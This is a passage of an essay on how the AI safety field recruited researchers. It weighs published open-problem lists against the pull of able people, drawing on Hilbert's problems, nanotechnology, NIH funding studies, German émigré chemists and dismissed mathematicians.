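In *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser cited precedents for his proposed document, starting with Einstein. According to the account he quoted, Einstein had failed to get his doctorate and was a junior clerk when he read a book by the mathematician Henri Poincaré that identified three unsolved problems: how ultraviolet light knocks electrons off metal, why pollen grains jiggle in water, and why experiments had failed to detect the ether, the supposed medium of light. Einstein's 1905 papers addressed all three.

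Poincaré's book can't have brought Einstein into physics, because he already had a degree in the subject and had published papers on it. The book may have helped him choose what to work on, and the agenda argument does predict cases like this, in which an able outsider starts from a published list. But Muehlhauser picked a reader who succeeded, and we don't know how many others tried the same problems and failed.

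David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 are the best-known list in mathematics, and by Muehlhauser's count mathematicians solved about half of them during the 20th century. The people who solved them were generally in mathematics already. Max Dehn, who quickly solved the third, was Hilbert's student. Paul Cohen, who did decisive work on the first in 1963, had trained in another branch of mathematics and was new to set theory. Yuri Matiyasevich was a student in Leningrad when his supervisor suggested the tenth, and in 1970 he completed a solution that three American researchers had begun.

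Cohen's case shows that a famous problem can attract someone from a neighbouring specialty. Matiyasevich's case shows that, with a supervisor's help, a student can find a first task in a list more than 60 years old. They already thought mathematics was worthwhile. Every mathematician had heard of Hilbert's problems, so both men also knew that solving one would establish their reputations, whereas solving a problem on MIRI's list in 2014 would have impressed only a few dozen people.

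Muehlhauser also cited a list of 14 open problems in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. He dated the list to 2006, but Mark Bedau and colleagues published it in 2000. It came from an existing community that had already been holding conferences for more than a decade. Muehlhauser claimed that the list continued to guide research in the field, which could be true even if it never recruited anyone.

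Of his other two precedents, one offered collaboration and the other money. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help solve a problem. This became the Polymath project, and the participants probably had a solution after seven weeks. They included a high-school teacher, but also Terence Tao, who, like Gowers, had won the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems. One commenter thought this a poor example because Grigori Perelman, the only person to solve one, had refused the prize. Perelman was already an accomplished geometer.

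### Nanotechnology

At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky gave his own precedent, the Foresight Institute, which had tried and failed to win academics over to nanotechnology. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute in 1986. Drexler wanted tiny machines that would build products with atomic precision, and in 1992 he set out the physics and engineering in a long technical book, *Nanosystems*.

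In 2000 the US government began a large national nanotechnology programme, which funded thousands of academics. They mostly did chemistry, materials science and electronics at very small scales rather than work on Drexler's machines, which the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley publicly argued were impossible. So the name attracted many researchers, but very few of them worked on the problems Drexler cared about.

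Hardly anyone took up Drexler's detailed public programme, which is evidence for the people argument. Another explanation is that chemists who thought his goal impossible had no reason to look for a first task, however well he described one. The episode also supports GiveWell's concern about broad agendas, since academics could adopt the nanotechnology label and carry on with much the same research.

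In the same conversation, Karnofsky was more hopeful about new fields. According to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, he said there were plenty of cases in which people said stupid things about a subject before it was a field, then got much smarter once it had gained some credibility, though he didn't name any there. Yudkowsky preferred to assume that what he saw would continue. Nanotechnology fits neither view well. It gained credibility and good researchers, but those researchers used the credibility to study other things.

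### The price of changing a scientist's direction

A call for proposals combines an agenda with money. Scientists can propose their own ideas to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, but NIH also publishes requests for work on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much money it takes to get a scientist to move towards a requested topic.

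According to the American Council on Science and Health, he first measured how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier work by comparing the wording of their past abstracts with the research objectives in each request. This method assumes that people who use the same terms do similar science. He then estimated how this distance and the funding affected the decision to apply, accounting for scientists' expectations about who else would compete.

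Changing scientists' direction was very expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early draft in which Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. He called a move of this size a "qualitatively small difference". The published paper's abstract omits the figure but still describes the switching costs as large.

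NIH's requests are public and explain what the funder wants, yet established scientists need a lot of money to change their research topics even slightly. A description without money would presumably have less effect. This favours the people argument, at least for researchers who already have their own programme. It also suggests that most applicants to AISI's 2025 call were already working on something close to what it asked for. AISI's average award was about £450,000 for a whole project, well below the extra $1 million a year in Myers's draft.

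Targeted calls may still be worth their additional cost, as Myers found that more productive scientists pursued these grants. He estimated how productive the grants were by comparing applications in groups defined by disease, scientific review panel and year (Myers, online appendix).

His estimate is probably too high for machine-learning researchers. A medical laboratory may have to replace equipment and retrain staff to change topic, whereas someone who trains neural networks can often use the same computers and much of the same code. The estimate applies even less to students, who have little earlier work to abandon.

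### Chemists who fled to the United States

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists from German universities. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) used these dismissals to test whether talented people draw others into their fields. In a longer draft, Moser and colleagues (2013) traced 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria. The authorities dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

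Moser and colleagues studied the 166 technical classes of American patents in which any of the 535 held a patent. Sixty of these classes had a patent by at least one émigré, and the other 106 served as a comparison. They counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own, and entrants, meaning inventors patenting in a class for the first time.

| Average per class and year | 1920–32 | 1933–70 |
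|---|---|---|
| American patents, émigré classes | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| American patents, other classes | 218.4 | 248.6 |
| Entrants, émigré classes | 116.1 | 179.3 |
| Entrants, other classes | 175.1 | 162.8 |

American patents rose by 138.0 a year in the émigré classes and by 30.2 in the others, a difference of 107.8. After accounting for the age of each technology, foreign patenting, and agreements between firms to share patents, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés added 75.4 patents per class per year, an increase of 31%.

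The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow. To check this, Moser and colleagues looked at the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could hardly have been planning for American careers. This gave a larger effect, 71%, possibly because anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. For instance, the chemical company Du Pont rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

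Newcomers account for most of the growth. By the more cautious method, an extra 58 inventors a year entered each émigré class, and 44 of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who were already active in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive and may have become slightly less so.

The emigration of German chemists to the United States is good evidence that able people attract others. Americans could already read German chemistry before 1933, and German chemists already held American patents. The émigrés' arrival also allowed them to teach, collaborate and give advice in person. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, 83% of them only in the émigrés' patent classes. Part of the rise is explained by the fact that a person had to patent with an émigré to be in the group, but fewer than a quarter of these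 patents were held jointly with émigrés.

The effect was slow to appear and peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. By then there had been a war and a great expansion of American science, which may have helped the émigré classes more than the others. When Moser and colleagues controlled for each class's earlier trend, many of the estimates for single years were no longer statistically significant. Part of the effect attributed to the 26 professors may also have come from other émigrés, since at least 34 younger chemists moved to the United States too and patented mostly in the same classes. A first patent is also a rough measure of recruitment, because a chemist can work in a field for years without patenting anything.

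### Students who lost their professors

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compares doctoral students in German mathematics departments that lost strong mathematicians to dismissals with students elsewhere. About 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, including some of the most eminent, lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, according to *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010). The comparison was possible because some departments lost more than others.

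A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors had these effects on a doctoral student:

- a 13-point higher chance, in percentage terms, of publishing the dissertation in a top journal
- a 10-point higher chance of becoming a full professor
- a 16-point higher chance that anyone would ever cite the student's work
- 6.3 more citations over a lifetime

The students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals.

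Students who lost their professors could still read Hilbert's problems and everything else in the library, but that didn't make up for the loss. This supports the version of the people argument in which researchers learn by working beside someone who can already do the work. It also fits what employers told MATS about references, since a famous professor can recommend a student to journals and hiring committees as well as teach them. Waldinger's study can't show that written problems are useless, because students in both kinds of department had the same texts and the comparison therefore doesn't measure what the texts contributed. The students had also already chosen mathematics, so the study covers only the last two steps of recruitment, becoming able to contribute and staying in the field.

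Established researchers seem to depend much less on the people around them than students do. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that the quality of professors' local colleagues did not affect their productivity, though the quality of their co-authors did. A professor with good collaborators in other cities might therefore do well working from a public agenda and corresponding by email, while a student with the same agenda would struggle.

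Losing good people also damaged later recruitment. Moser and colleagues mention Waldinger's finding that departments that lost people to dismissals published much less for a long time because the quality of their hires fell. Perhaps strong candidates went elsewhere, or the remaining professors were worse at choosing whom to hire.

### Eminent scientists who keep newcomers away

Able people do not always attract others. Moser and colleagues also describe research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet collapse. American mathematicians in the same fields published less afterwards, and some moved to other fields to avoid the competition. University posts and journal pages were limited, at least in the short run.

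In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for a similar effect in medical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found articles with similar wording and subject keywords, and each set of articles counted as a subfield. The researchers compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 built from similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

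After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% less in the scientist's subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Growth among non-collaborators was strongest in the most influential work, with papers in the top 1% by citations increasing by about 38%. Most of the growth came from scientists who had not been very active in the subfield before and generally had established careers elsewhere.

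Few of the dead scientists had been able to block anyone directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist in the more highly cited half of the group, compared with about 4% for the other half.

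This finding fits neither argument well. The outsiders worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, using newer ideas from other areas, so they probably hadn't lacked problems to work on. If they had stayed away because of the subfield's leading figure, a better list of problems would not have helped. But that leading figure could already do the work and, according to the people argument, should have been the field's main asset.

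Subfields also seemed harder to enter when people in them worked on very similar things. Among the subfields of the most highly cited scientists, papers by non-collaborators rose by 22% where the existing research was loosely related and 7% where it was closely related. The difference may be due to chance, and the two kinds of subfield may differ in other ways. If similar work does discourage outsiders, an agenda that gets everyone to agree on the same questions and methods could make a field less inviting to them, which would be another reason to have several agendas.

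The newcomers did not publish more in total than before. They moved effort from other subfields, so those subfields lost at least part of what this one gained. Someone who thinks AI safety is much more important than most computer science would welcome such a move, but it wouldn't increase the number of scientists.

### Applying the results to a young field

Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside the life sciences, where researchers cluster in small, nearly independent subfields. They also suggest, though they had no data on this, that control by a few leaders might help a new field because people can build on shared assumptions and methods. Yudkowsky could have used this suggestion to defend a small group that he trained himself.

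A dominant figure might deter people more in a field of five researchers than in one of five thousand, since there are fewer others to work with. But he also controls much less in the small field. Amodei and Steinhardt came to the 2013 meeting thinking that MIRI's strategy was bad, and less than three years later they published their own agenda for an audience that had never needed Yudkowsky's approval. A medical researcher in a mature subfield would have found it harder to bypass its leading scientist.

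The émigré chemists came to a country with large chemical companies and many universities, so the people they inspired could find jobs. An equally inspiring scientist at MIRI in 2015 would have produced far fewer visible recruits, because MIRI had so little money to hire them. By 2025, AI safety had about 620 full-time technical researchers, which made it closer to the field that Moser and colleagues studied, though still much smaller.

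These economists could also count patents, citations and professorships, which most chemists and mathematicians accept as rough signs of good work. People in AI safety didn't agree on such signs. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought half the topics on MIRI's agenda were unlikely to matter, so if a study had found 50 new papers on decision theory, the advisers would have seen a diversion where MIRI saw success.

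Myers's estimate doesn't include the difficulty of changing careers, which was especially great in the early years of AI safety. The scientists he studied stayed in medical research whichever topic they chose, with the same journals, promotion committees and funder. A young mathematician who took up Friendly AI in 2012 was leaving a career in which departments would hire them for one in which almost nobody would. Publishing a list of open problems didn't create jobs for such mathematicians, though it could help them choose what to work on.
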